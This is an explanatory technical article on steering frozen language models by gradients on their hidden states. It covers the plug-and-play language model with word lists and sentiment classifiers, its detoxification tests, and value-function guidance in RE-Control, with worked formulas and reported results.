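# Steering a language model by gradients on its hidden states, with attribute classifiers and value functions as guides

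## How a language model writes, and what it means to push its hidden state

A language model is a neural network that estimates how likely each possible next word is, given the text so far. People usually control what it writes by rewording the prompt or by training the network further, which changes its weights (the numbers it learned in training, also called parameters). Gradient-based steering instead keeps the weights fixed and changes the intermediate numbers that the network computes as it writes. A second model, usually a small one, scores those numbers for some property of the text, and calculus gives the change that would raise the score. We call this second model the guide model, or guide.

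*Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) brought the approach to text. Its guides were attribute models, which estimate how likely the text is to have a property such as a topic or a sentiment. *Aligning Large Language Models with Representation Editing* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) instead used a value function, which predicts, partway through a response, the reward that the finished response will get. Nearly all the evidence on either kind of guide comes from open models of 0.3 to 14 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

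### One generation step

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the vectors it receives and adds it to them, so the vector at each position is a running sum, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. A hidden state is the vector at a token's position after a given layer. The LLaMA-type model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), for example, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state.

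Each layer has a feed-forward part, which handles each position separately, and an attention part, which carries information from one position to another. For attention, the layer computes a query, a key and a value vector at every position. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, turns the matches into weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to sum the values. Later positions play no part, so a token's keys and values stay the same as the text grows, and software can store them in a key-value cache and reuse them. Earlier tokens influence later ones only through this cache.

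Dathathri and colleagues write the whole step compactly. With xₜ for the latest token and Hₜ for the cache,

oₜ₊₁, Hₜ₊₁ = LM(xₜ, Hₜ)

The vector oₜ₊₁ is the pre-logit state, the last hidden state at the last position. (A final normalisation, which rescales the vector, comes between the last layer and the output, as *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) sets out.) An output matrix W then multiplies the pre-logit state and gives one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores z into probabilities:

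pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

If a vocabulary had only two tokens, with scores 2 and 1, softmax would give them probabilities of about 73% and 27%. A real vocabulary has many thousands of tokens, and each gets a probability. In an example from a Stanford (2025) lecture, the text so far is "So long and thanks for all". The model computes a probability for every word from "aardvark" onwards, and the program picks "the". The program appends its pick to the text and repeats the step until it draws a special token that marks the end.

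Dathathri and colleagues call o the "logit vector", and Kong and colleagues call it "logits". In most other writing, the logits are the scores produced by multiplying o by W.

Suppose someone adds a vector u, the perturbation, to the pre-logit state o before the multiplication by W. The scores become W(o + u) = Wo + Wu. If Wu raises the second token's score by 1 and leaves the other unchanged, the odds in the two-token example move from 73:27 to 50:50. The program still draws a token at random, but from a different distribution. A perturbation in a lower layer or in the cache has a less simple effect, because the layers above transform it before it reaches the scores.

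### A gradient on activations

A useful u has to come from somewhere. With 4,096 numbers to adjust, trial and error is hopeless, and the gradient replaces it. The gradient of a score with respect to a vector is a list of slopes, one for each number in the vector: how fast the score would rise if that number went up a little. Ferrando and colleagues describe it as a measure of sensitivity. Write g for the guide's score and h for the hidden state, and for a small perturbation

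g(h + u) ≈ g(h) + ∇g(h) · u

A small perturbation along ∇g(h) raises the right-hand side more than any other perturbation of the same length. The approximation holds only near h, so a long step in the same direction may raise the score less than the formula predicts, or lower it.

Training also uses gradients, but it computes the gradient of an error with respect to the weights, averages it over many examples, and changes the weights permanently. Steering keeps the weights of both the language model and the guide fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the activations, the numbers that the network has just computed for this one text. The change lasts only for the current response, so the next user gets the original model. Both methods compute the gradient with a backward pass, which works back through the network from the error or the guide's score. *A Survey of Test-Time Compute*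 (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that a backward pass typically takes about twice as long as a forward pass. The location of the edited state determines how much of the network the backward pass must cross. If the guide reads the pre-logit state directly, the backward pass only has to go through the guide.

The method requires that the guide's score be differentiable and that the user can read and overwrite the model's activations. Commercial services that return only text don't give this access, so researchers outside the large companies work with open models.

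### The loop

At each token, steering goes through five steps:

1. Read the current state: the hidden state, the key-value cache, or some part of them.
2. Score it with the guide.
3. Take the gradient of the score with respect to the state.
4. Move the state a small distance along the gradient.
5. Compute the token probabilities from the moved state, draw a token, append it, and return to the first step.

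Kong and colleagues write the move as an update to the perturbation, which starts at zero:

u ← u + α ∇g(h + u)

The step size α sets how far each update goes. The software may repeat the scoring, the gradient and the update several times before it draws a token. Kong and colleagues use terms from control theory to describe the language model as a dynamical system, whose state changes from step to step. The randomly drawn token is the noise, and u is the control signal.

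Control engineers call such a scheme closed-loop, because each correction depends on the system's current state. A simpler alternative is a fixed steering vector, which the software prepares in advance and adds at every step, whatever the state is. Ji and colleagues describe a method called ActAdd, which runs the model on two prompts with contrasting meanings, subtracts one set of hidden states from the other, and adds the difference during generation. Once the vector exists, steering needs no guide and no backward pass. Kong and colleagues object that a constant push takes no account of how the text develops, so a response that already has the desired tone gets the same push as one that lacks it. Ji and colleagues also mention a variant whose strength fades from token to token, but it is still open-loop because the fading follows the same schedule whatever the model has written.

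How much the two approaches differ depends on the guide. If the guide is linear, g(h) = w · h, its gradient is w everywhere, so a closed loop that edits h adds the same vector each time. Kong and colleagues built their fixed-vector comparison this way, by fitting a linear model to predict reward from the hidden state and then shifting the state along the model's weights. If the guide is a logistic classifier that outputs a probability q that the attribute is present, the gradient of log q is (1 − q)w. The direction is constant, but the push weakens as q approaches one, unless the method rescales its gradients. The direction varies only when the guide is nonlinear or layers of the language model lie between the edited state and the guide.

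### Why the guide's score is not enough

A text can score highly with a guide and still be gibberish. Dathathri and colleagues therefore start from Bayes' rule:

p(x|a) ∝ p(a|x) p(x)

Here x is the text and a is the attribute. The unmodified language model gives p(x), the probability of the text, and the attribute model gives p(a|x), its estimate of the probability that the text has the attribute. The user wants to sample from p(x|a), the distribution of texts given the attribute, which is proportional to the product of these two probabilities.

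Some invented numbers show why both factors matter. Suppose the attribute is a positive tone. The language model gives a neutral sentence p(x) = 10⁻⁹ and the classifier gives it p(a|x) = 0.1, for a product of 10⁻¹⁰. A warm sentence has p(x) = 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ and p(a|x) = 0.9, for a product of 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. A jumble of cheerful adjectives has p(x) = 10⁻²⁰ and p(a|x) = 0.99, for a product of about 10⁻²⁰. The warm sentence has the highest product, although the neutral sentence has a higher p(x) and the jumble has a higher p(a|x).

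One could apply the rule without gradients by drawing many texts from p(x) and keeping the one with the highest p(a|x). This is practical unless the attribute is rare, because then it takes many samples to find a text that has it. Gradients are convenient because taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, log p(a|x) + log p(x) plus a constant, and the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. A method can therefore take one step toward the attribute and another toward ordinary text, or add the two and take a single step. Several such steps in hidden-state space only approximate sampling from p(x|a). When the guide is a value function, the formula no longer applies literally, since a predicted reward is not a probability. Kong and colleagues keep the same balance by seeking a high expected reward minus a penalty on the size of u, so that the state stays close to the one the unmodified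 model computed.

The idea came from image generation. In *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016) connected a generator, which turns a vector of numbers called a code into a picture, to a separate classifier that identifies what a picture shows. They passed a code through both networks and computed the gradient of the classifier's confidence in the chosen class with respect to the code. Each update had three terms: a pull toward codes typical of real images, a push toward the chosen class, and a little random noise for variety. Methods without the pull toward realistic images tend to produce "fooling" images, which a classifier labels with high confidence but no person can recognise. The classifier could be replaced, hence "plug and play". When Nguyen and colleagues swapped in one trained on 205 kinds of scene, the same generator produced alleys and hotel rooms,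 classes it had never been trained on. They also attached a captioning network and generated images from short descriptions, though these were of lower quality and included some fooling images. Applying the idea to text is more complicated because an image code can be revised hundreds of times before anyone looks at the picture, whereas each token is fixed as soon as a language model draws it, so steering can then affect only the tokens that follow.

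### Measures and datasets

Experiments on steering need a measure of how far it has moved the model. KL divergence compares the steered distribution over tokens, p̃, with the original one, p:

KL(p̃ ‖ p) = Σᵢ p̃ᵢ log(p̃ᵢ / pᵢ)

It is zero when the two are identical and grows as they become more different. In the earlier example, the shift from 73:27 to 50:50 gives a value of about 0.12 with natural logarithms.

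Perplexity serves as an automatic measure of fluency. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token that a language model assigns to a text. A perplexity of 40 means that the model's average uncertainty about each token equals that of a choice among 40 equally likely tokens. Lower values mean more predictable text, which can include dull repetition. Dathathri and colleagues compute perplexity with a different language model from the one that generated the text, and acknowledge that other researchers have questioned how useful it is for open-ended writing.

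A reward model is trained on human preferences between pairs of responses and gives each complete response a score. Only differences between scores are meaningful. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), by Bai, Jones and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, a score difference of Δ corresponds to a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)) that a person prefers the higher-scoring response, so a response that scores one point higher has about a 73% chance of being preferred.

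The win rate is the share of responses that a judge, either a person or another language model, prefers to a reference response. In their main test, Kong and colleagues compare each response with the one the dataset marks as preferred. In another test, the dataset has no such responses, so they compare each response with the unmodified model's output. Win rates from the two tests are not comparable, because the win rate depends heavily on the reference.

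Many of the later experiments use HH-RLHF, a dataset that Bai and colleagues collected. Crowdworkers chatted with a language model and saw two candidate responses at each turn. In the helpfulness part, they asked for help and picked the more helpful and honest response. In the harmlessness part, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful response, so the other response is the preferred one for training. The current version has 160,800 training pairs and 8,552 test pairs.

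Its labels are noisy. Bai and colleagues let the crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmful" for themselves, and found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with them only about 63% of the time. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, checked preferred responses from the harmlessness part by hand and judged 11.8% acceptable, meaning that the model declined for safety reasons or explained the problem. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model failed to give a useful answer, and 43.7% were harmful but less so than the alternative. Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, used an AI model to review the test set and found problems with 18.4% of randomly drawn pairs. That figure is uncertain, since all three of the AI reviewers they tried agreed on only 48% of the pairs they examined. The noise affects steering experiments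 because reward models learn from these labels, and because a win against the "preferred" response can be a win over a poor answer.

The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) infers preferences from Reddit votes instead of paying annotators. Stanford researchers collected 385,000 pairs of comments, all written by people, from 18 question-and-answer communities. Early comments get more votes because more readers see them, so the researchers inferred a preference only where the later comment had the higher score. The labels reflect what Reddit users find helpful, not factual accuracy, and the researchers advise against using them to reduce harm. A visible high score also attracts more votes, so a label may differ from what readers would choose independently. A preference model trained with the researchers' recommended settings predicts 72 to 73% of the test labels correctly, so it would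 give a guide the wrong training signal on more than a quarter of the pairs.

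## Attribute classifiers as guides: the plug-and-play language model

In 2019, getting a language model to write about science or in a positive tone usually required training it further, or training a new model with those options built in. Dathathri and colleagues, most of them at Uber's AI laboratory, developed the Plug and Play Language Model (PPLM), which leaves the language model unchanged and steers it with an attribute model. They used the 345-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which OpenAI had released that year. The attribute model is either a list of words, which needs no training, or a classifier with about a thousand parameters per class. Madotto, Molino and Liu (2019), in *Controlling Text Generation with Plug and Play Language Models*, compare the arrangement to a mouse that sits on a mammoth and tells it where to go.

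### Shifting the key-value cache

PPLM edits the key-value cache H, so each change affects everything generated afterward. Dathathri and colleagues describe the edits as "gradual reinterpretations of the past". The words already written stay the same, but the model attends to different keys and values for them.

At each token, the program sets a perturbation ΔH to zero and then updates it several times:

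ΔH ← ΔH + α ∇ log p(a | H + ΔH) / ‖∇ log p(a | H + ΔH)‖^γ

The gradient is taken with respect to ΔH, α is the step size, and the double bars stand for the gradient's length. The exponent γ controls how much that length affects the step. With γ = 0, the program would use the raw gradient, so a steep score would produce a long step. With γ = 1, the setting for classifiers, each step has length α however steep the score is. The program computes the gradient's length separately for each layer.

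Dathathri and colleagues report 3 to 10 updates per token. For sentiment they used ten updates with α = 0.03, so the cache of any one layer moves by at most 0.3 per token. For word lists they used three updates with α = 0.01 and γ = 1.5, and edited the keys and values of only the five most recent tokens, which gave more fluent text. For these lists, they also divided by the largest gradient length so far in the passage instead of the current one. This makes the steps smaller where a word from the list would be out of place, since a text about space needs such a word only now and then.

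After the last update, the program runs the model once more with H + ΔH to get a steered distribution p̃ for the next token. In Uber AI's *run pplm*, the released program, the next token starts from the shifted cache, so the shifts accumulate. At every step, the program also runs the unmodified model over the whole text so far to get an original distribution p for comparison. Unlike the image method of Nguyen and colleagues, PPLM adds no random noise to its updates. Its outputs vary because tokens are drawn at random.

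### A list of words as the guide

The simpler guide is a bag of words, a list of words that belong to a topic. The list for space has 18, among them "planet", "orbit" and "astronaut". The guide's score is the log of their total probability as the next token:

log p(a|x) = log Σᵢ p[wᵢ]

The slope of this score with respect to a listed word's logit is pᵢ/S − pᵢ, where pᵢ is the word's probability and S is the total probability of all the listed words. For an unlisted word with probability pⱼ, the slope is −pⱼ. Suppose the listed words have a total probability of 1%, and one of them has 0.9%. Its slope is about 0.89, while the slopes of the other listed words add up to about 0.10. The push therefore goes mostly to the listed word that was already the most likely.

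*PPLM Revisited* (2022), a reproduction on the blog of the machine-learning conference ICLR, ran into this problem with a list containing "sport", "classify", "representation" and "instance", which produced text mostly about sport. Giving the rarer words larger weights in the sum moved the text toward technical subjects. The released program also drops any listed word that the tokeniser splits into several tokens, so a long technical term may have no influence.

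The program has to shift the cache, which moves the pre-logit state, so it cannot raise the logits of the listed words one at a time. Other words rise along with them. In one sample steered toward science, "question" and "philosophers" appeared before "laws", the first word from the list. Dathathri and colleagues regard this effect on other words as the main advantage over boosting keywords directly.

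The guide cannot distinguish between the senses in which a word is used. Steering the opening "The pizza" toward space produced a description of a restaurant with "seating space with space to accommodate two additional space spaces".

### A classifier as the guide

Sentiment is harder to capture in a word list, so Dathathri and colleagues trained a classifier for it. They ran GPT-2 over sentences from SST-5, a set of film-review sentences labelled in five grades from very negative to very positive. They averaged the pre-logit states over all positions in each sentence and trained a single layer to predict the grade from the average. The average has 1,024 numbers, so each grade needs 1,024 weights and one constant, for a total of 5,125 parameters.

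A classifier of this kind can score the text so far, but that text is already fixed, so steering depends on how the score would change with the next token. Ordinary differentiation can't calculate this change, because the program draws the token at random, and a jump from one word to another has no slope. General methods can estimate gradients through random draws, but Dathathri and colleagues expected them to slow convergence.

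They avoided the draw. Instead of choosing one token, the program averages the embeddings (input vectors) of the whole vocabulary, weighted by the steered probabilities:

e = Σᵢ p̃ᵢ eᵢ

It feeds e into the model as if it were the next token, adds the resulting state to the running average, and scores that average with the classifier. Every step is now differentiable, so the gradient passes from the classifier back through the model to e, then to the probabilities, and then to ΔH. In the released code, this look-ahead pass reads the unmodified cache, so ΔH can affect the score only by changing the next-token probabilities.

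The estimate is biased, as Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge. If "delicious" and "disgusting" are equally likely, e lies halfway between their embeddings, at a point that corresponds to no word. Because the network is nonlinear, its output for the average embedding differs from the average of its outputs for the two words.

### Keeping the text ordinary

Without safeguards, the updates soon produce what Dathathri and colleagues call fooling examples. Madotto and colleagues give "great great great great great" as an example of text produced by optimising positivity alone. PPLM has two safeguards, one within the updates and one applied after them.

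In each update, the program subtracts a penalty from the guide's score before it takes the gradient. The penalty is 0.01 times the KL divergence of the steered distribution from the original. Its gradient is zero at the start of a text, when the two distributions are identical, and grows as they separate. The penalty is light, since a KL divergence of 1 lowers the objective about as much as a fall in the attribute's estimated probability from 0.50 to 0.495.

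After the updates, the program draws the next token from a geometric mean of the two distributions:

p_final ∝ p̃^γgm · p^(1 − γgm)

Setting γgm to 1 would give the steered distribution, and setting it to 0 would give the original. Dathathri and colleagues found that values from 0.8 to 0.95 worked well. If the steered model gives a token a probability of 0.2 and the original model gives it 0.0001, then with γgm = 0.9 the product is 0.093 before rescaling, less than half the steered value. If the original probability were 0.00000001, the product would be 0.037. The rule hardly changes the probabilities of tokens on which the two distributions agree, but it reduces the steered probability of tokens to which the original model gives a very low probability. The program then samples from the ten most probable tokens.

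These safeguards don't protect against a large step size. Dathathri and colleagues published one continuation of "The potato" for each of several step sizes used to steer toward science. At 0.005 or less, the text reads like an encyclopedia entry on potatoes. Researchers and health studies appear at 0.01, and electron spin resonance at 0.04. At 0.05, the text repeats the word "experiment" over and over. In their examples, ending the updates after 20 tokens prevented most of this repetition.

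### What the gradients contributed

Dathathri and colleagues compared four variants, with and without gradient updates and with and without reranking. To rerank, the program wrote ten texts and kept those that the attribute model scored highest. It also discarded repetitive texts.

The topic experiment used seven word lists and 20 neutral openings such as "In summary". Each variant generated three texts for each combination, 420 in total. Annotators saw texts in pairs without knowing which variant had produced them, and marked one, both or neither as on topic. Three people judged each pair, and the majority determined the topic label. Annotators also rated fluency from 1 to 5. Perplexity was computed with GPT, GPT-2's predecessor. Dist-1, Dist-2 and Dist-3 measure variety as the number of distinct words, word pairs and word triples relative to the length of the text.

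| Topic control | On topic (%) | Perplexity | Dist-1 | Dist-2 | Dist-3 | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 11.1 | 39.9 | 0.37 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 3.60 |
| Unsteered, reranked | 15.8 | 38.4 | 0.38 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 3.68 |
| Gradients | 46.9 | 43.6 | 0.36 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 3.39 |
| Gradients, reranked | 51.7 | 44.0 | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 3.52 |

For topics, most of the improvement came from the gradients, which reduced fluency slightly. Reranking alone could help less because few unsteered texts were on topic. The program kept three texts out of every ten, and if about 11% of unsteered texts are on topic, ten texts contain about one. Even a perfect ranker would have reached only about 36%, well below the 46.9% that the gradients achieved with a single draw. With gradients and reranking together, success ranged from 27% for the military to 69% for politics.

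The sentiment experiment was smaller, with three texts for each combination of 15 openings and two target sentiments, or 90 texts per variant. A second classifier, trained on a different set of film reviews, also judged the texts as a check on the annotators.

| Sentiment control | Correct, human (%) | Correct, classifier (%) | Perplexity | Dist-1 | Dist-2 | Dist-3 | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
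| Unsteered | 19.3 | 52.2 | 42.1 | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 3.54 |
| Unsteered, reranked | 41.5 | 62.2 | 44.6 | 0.37 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 3.65 |
| Gradients | 39.6 | 64.4 | 41.8 | 0.33 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 2.79 |
| Gradients, reranked | 73.7 | 78.8 | 46.6 | 0.36 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 3.29 |

Here the gradients alone did no better than reranking alone, and they lowered human ratings of fluency from 3.54 to 2.79. Perplexity was slightly lower for the steered texts, so someone relying on it alone would not have noticed the loss of fluency.

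The results also differed between the two sentiments, which the averages don't show. In the positive half of the experiment, annotators judged only 3.7% of unsteered texts positive. Reranking raised this to 28.1% and gradients to 41.5%. In the negative half, they judged 34.8% of unsteered texts negative. Reranking raised this to 54.8%, while gradients left it almost unchanged at 37.8%. This fits Dathathri and colleagues' explanation for the strength of reranking, that it works when the model often produces the attribute unprompted. Gradients are more useful when the model rarely does so. They also tried a clickbait classifier, with which gradients alone scored 33.3%, slightly below the unsteered model's 36.3%.

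Combining gradient steering with reranking gave the best results in both experiments. For sentiment, reranking added 22 points to unsteered text and 34 points to steered text, so the gradients seem to have given the ranker better candidates. Some of the recovery in fluency, from 2.79 to 3.29, probably comes from the filter that discarded repetitive texts.

ICLR Blog Track had less success with topics. With the released notebook, the opening "The potato" and the military word list, only one of three texts contained a military word, and that text read more like writing about cooking. After tuning, all three contained one, but they had no real connection to potatoes. The bloggers then tried 400 random combinations of settings on 31 pairs of openings and word lists. Larger steps and a greater weight on the steered distribution lowered perplexity but made the text more repetitive, so no setting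 was best for both perplexity and repetition.

A good prompt often set the topic better than a word list did. Steering with fifty words from a machine-learning glossary produced vaguely technical text, whereas the prompt "The model is trained on the Iris dataset" with no steering produced text about machine learning. These judgements are based on a few samples, but they suggest that word lists work best with neutral openings like those in the ablation.

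Some of the difficulty may come from the software. In the notes to their code, Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues warn that the published settings suit only the exact model and classifier from the paper. The best settings for the versions in the main folder differ by a factor of about five.

### Against CTRL and weighted decoding

CTRL, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters, was the strongest alternative at the time. Its developers trained it with about 50 control codes, such as "Politics" or "Reviews Rating: 5.0", which the user puts in front of the text. In paired comparisons with reranked PPLM, annotators judged 50.0% of CTRL's texts and 56.0% of PPLM's to be on topic. Fluency was nearly equal, at 3.63 for CTRL and 3.61 for PPLM. CTRL did better on sentiment, where annotators judged 76.7% of its texts to match the target, against 70.0% of PPLM's. Its training data included reviews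 with ratings, and the external classifier assigned the target sentiment to 96.6% of its texts.

The averages make the topic comparison look more even than it was. CTRL has no codes for space or the military, so the test covered five topics. For religion, Dathathri and colleagues used the code "Christianity", and CTRL scored 100%; on the other four topics it scored between 25% and 50%. PPLM had the advantage of choosing from ten candidates, while CTRL wrote one text per opening. One can reasonably conclude that a small model with a plug-in guide roughly matched a model more than four times its size, and could handle topics for which CTRL had no code.

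Weighted decoding, a form of guided decoding, changes the probabilities of candidate tokens directly, so comparing it with PPLM tests whether the hidden states need editing at all. For topics, weighted decoding multiplied the probability of each listed word by 11 and sampled from the top five tokens. For sentiment, it multiplied each token's probability by the classifier's estimate for the text with that token added. PPLM scored 47.8% on topics and 61.1% on sentiment, compared with 35.7% and 18.9% for weighted decoding.

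Weighted decoding scored almost the same on sentiment as unsteered text, so it had essentially no effect. This is probably because the classifier reads the mean hidden state over the whole passage, and after 50 tokens one more token makes up about 2% of that mean. The classifier's estimates for different candidate tokens are then nearly equal, so multiplying by them changes little. PPLM has the same weak signal, but its normalised update scales the gradient up to a fixed length. The comparison therefore doesn't show that editing hidden states beats guided decoding in general. Dathathri and colleagues call weighted decoding a weak baseline and report only one boost value for the topic words. In the results for individual topics, weighted decoding scored 63.3% on law, where reranked PPLM had scored 40.6% in the ablation.

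PPLM can also supply training data for a model that no longer needs steering. *Plug-and-Play Conversational Models* (2020) applied the same update to a dialogue model, using only classifiers because they don't require anyone to pick keywords. In *Taming the Beast*, Madotto (2021) describes how PPLM first generates responses in a given style to 1,000 conversations, and small added layers, called adapters, then learn to imitate those responses. Each style adds less than 1.5% to the model's parameters, and generation needs no gradients, which makes the system practical for live chat, but every style requires a separate round of training.

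### Detoxification

To make GPT-2 less toxic, Dathathri and colleagues trained a one-layer classifier on a public set of toxic comments and moved the cache against the classifier's gradient. They tested this method on two kinds of prompt, without reranking, and four volunteers labelled the texts.

The adversarial prompts were ten strings of word fragments that a search program had optimised to make GPT-2 produce racist text. Without steering, GPT-2 wrote toxic text in 318 of 500 samples (63.6%), and PPLM reduced this to 23 (4.6%). Toxicity fell for all ten strings, and the highest rate for any string after steering was 12%.

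The natural prompts were the names of three groups, with 50 samples each. Toxicity went from 10% to 6% for "Asians", from 12% to 4% for "Jews", and from 8% to 10% for "Blacks". None of these changes is statistically significant, and the last is a difference of one text. With so few toxic texts to begin with, the test could have detected only a very large effect.

The result on adversarial prompts is convincing evidence that PPLM defends against those prompts, but weaker evidence that it reduces ordinary toxicity. An optimised string depends on exactly how the model processes it, and PPLM edits the string's keys and values. Part of the drop in toxicity may come simply from disturbing those keys and values. A control with a random perturbation of the same size would have shown how large that part is.

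Later tests on ordinary prompts gave mixed results. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), which introduced a large set of prompts for measuring toxic output, ranked PPLM among the three most effective methods it tested, though none eliminated toxic output. *Leashing the Inner Demons* (2022) used the same prompts with a larger GPT-2 and found that PPLM caused repetition and lowered toxicity by only 3.15 points, compared with 23.08 for the paper's own method. In *Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models* (2023), the average toxicity of the worst continuation was about the same with PPLM (0.520) as with a smaller, unsteered GPT-2 (0.527). PPLM's sensitivity to settings could explain some of the variation, since researchers have less reason to tune a rival's method carefully.

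A model steered by a toxicity classifier also picks up the classifier's mistakes. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) found that several detoxification methods degraded models' performance on African-American English and on text that mentions minority identities much more than on other text. Such language is associated with toxicity in the training data, so the methods steer away from it. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) confirmed the larger harm to African-American English. A drop in toxicity after a prompt such as "Jews" could therefore mean either that the model writes about the group with less hostility or that it changes the subject.

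### One token ahead

Both of PPLM's guides score at most one token ahead, so neither estimates how the passage will end. The bag of words scores only the distribution for the next token, and the classifier scores the average hidden state of the text so far plus one predicted token.

In one sample, Dathathri and colleagues steered the opening "The chicken" toward negative sentiment, and the model continued it as "chickenpox" and went on to describe a bad flu season. The fragment "pox" lowers the sentiment at once, so a guide that evaluates one token ahead favors it, even though it turns a text about chicken into a text about disease. When steering toward positive sentiment, the same kind of guide would push against a review that begins by listing a restaurant's faults, even though the review may end in warm praise.

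The released program has a look-ahead setting that defaults to one token. Raising it doesn't produce a real continuation, because the program feeds in the same averaged embedding at each extra step. A faithful look-ahead would need to compute a new distribution after every step, and the errors from averaging would compound.

Reranking is the only part of PPLM in which the attribute model scores a finished passage. That may be one reason it improved so much on gradients alone in the sentiment experiment, where the meaning of a text depends on how it ends. But reranking can only choose among complete texts; it cannot steer generation partway through a sentence. For that, the guide would have to predict from a partial text how the whole will score.

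## Value functions as guides: steering toward the reward of the finished response

Reward models learn from complete responses, but a guide has to score unfinished ones. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, proved that a reward model may give arbitrary scores to partial responses. The training loss depends only on the difference between the scores of a complete preferred response and a complete rejected one, so the scores of partial responses could take any values. In the extreme case, a reward model gives zero to every unfinished response and the correct score to every finished one. It would fit the training data perfectly, but as a guide it would have no effect until the last token.

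A real network probably does better than this because it tends to give similar scores to similar inputs, but its training doesn't ensure that the score of half a response reflects how the response will turn out. This is an example of the credit-assignment problem, which is to determine how much each token contributed to a score given only at the end.

A guide therefore needs a definition of what a partial response is worth, and researchers have proposed several. Rashid and colleagues train on pairs of partial responses, giving each the label of the complete response it came from, so the score reflects the chance that the completed response will be the preferred one. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) scores a partial response by its best possible completion. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, use the value function,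 which is the average reward over all the ways the unmodified model might complete the response.

A value function that predicts the average reward of an opening's completions can rank openings differently from one that predicts the reward of the best completion. Suppose one opening leads to a reward of 1 in nine completions out of ten and a reward of 10 in the tenth, while another always leads to a reward of 3. The second opening has the higher average, 3 against 1.9, but the first has the higher best reward, 10 against 3. The average suits a guide with a weak influence, because the model will usually complete the first opening in a way that earns only 1. The best reward suits a method that can reliably find the rare good completion.

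### A forerunner in machine translation

Editing a frozen model's hidden state to improve the finished text predates PPLM. Gu, Cho and Li (2017), in *Trainable Greedy Decoding for Neural Machine Translation*, tried it on translation systems built from recurrent networks, which carry one hidden state from word to word. An earlier method ran the system several times with random noise added to that state, which produced some better translations. Gu and colleagues replaced the noise with the output of a small network, the actor, which has 32 hidden units. The actor takes the current state and a summary of the source sentence, and produces a vector of 1,028 numbers that the program adds to the state.

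One of Gu and colleagues' goals was a high BLEU score, which measures how closely a translation matches a reference translation. BLEU has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so it provides no gradient for training the actor. They therefore trained a second network, the critic, to predict the BLEU score from the whole sequence of edited states. The actor then learned by following the critic's gradient.

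An accurate critic can still have a poor gradient. Gu and colleagues write that the critic's major goal is to estimate the gradient of the score, not the score itself. To improve this estimate, they added noise to the actor's edits during the critic's training, so that the critic learned from states around the ones the actor reached. They also gave more weight, when training the actor, to gradients from points where the critic's prediction was close to the true score. They trained 16 actors, for eight translation directions and two objectives, and report that they could not have trained them all without this weighting.

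The actors trained for BLEU raised BLEU but often worsened perplexity, and those trained for perplexity improved only perplexity. The gains were smaller with beam search, which keeps several candidate translations at once. *A Stable and Effective Learning Strategy for Trainable Greedy Decoding* (2018) extended the actor to convolutional and Transformer decoders.

Gu and colleagues had to discard the critic after training because it needed the reference translation as input, which doesn't exist for a new sentence. Kong and colleagues' method, RE-Control, has no actor. It keeps the network that predicts the reward and follows that network's gradient while the language model generates its response.

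### Generation as a control problem

Kong and colleagues treat generation as a stochastic dynamical system, with the drawn token as the noise and the perturbation uₜ as the control signal. The state sₜ consists of the key-value cache and the pre-logit state oₜ. The prompt sets the starting state, and the system stops when the model draws the end token. Both parts of the state can be perturbed in this formulation, but they edited only the pre-logit state in their experiments, which limits what an edit can change.

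The reward is zero at every step until the end token, when the complete response gets its score r. The score usually comes from a reward model, but a simple rule would also work, such as a reward of 1 for a summary of fewer than ten words. The aim is to choose the perturbations that maximise

E[r] − λ Σₜ ‖uₜ‖²

where λ sets the penalty on large perturbations. RE-Control doesn't solve this problem directly. It leaves out the penalty and keeps u small by taking a limited number of small steps.

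### Learning the value function

The value function V(s) is the expected final reward when the unmodified model continues from state s. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which relates the value of a state to the values of the states that may follow:

V(sₜ) = E[V(sₜ₊₁)] before the end token

V(sₜ) = r at the end token

Suppose a user asks for something dangerous, and the model begins its reply with "Sure" 60% of the time and "Sorry" 40% of the time. If the average reward is 2 for replies that begin with "Sure" and 7 for replies that begin with "Sorry", the value before the first word is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 7 = 4.

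To learn V, Kong and colleagues had the unmodified model write one response to each training prompt, saved the pre-logit state at every token, and scored the complete response with the reward model. They then trained a small network to minimise

L = Σₜ (V(sₜ) − stop-grad(vₜ))²

The target vₜ is r at the end token and V(sₜ₊₁) everywhere else. In the example, the target for the first state is sometimes 2 and sometimes 7. The prediction with the lowest average squared error is 4, which is also the value given by the Bellman equation.

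The stop-gradient operation makes the training program treat the target as a fixed number. Otherwise, the program could also reduce the error by moving the later prediction toward the earlier one, which is the wrong direction because only the end of the response has a known reward. The reward corrects the prediction at the last token, which then becomes the target for the token before it, and so on toward the beginning. Mudgal and colleagues prove that a simpler target, the final reward at every position, also leads toward the right value function if the responses come from the unmodified model.

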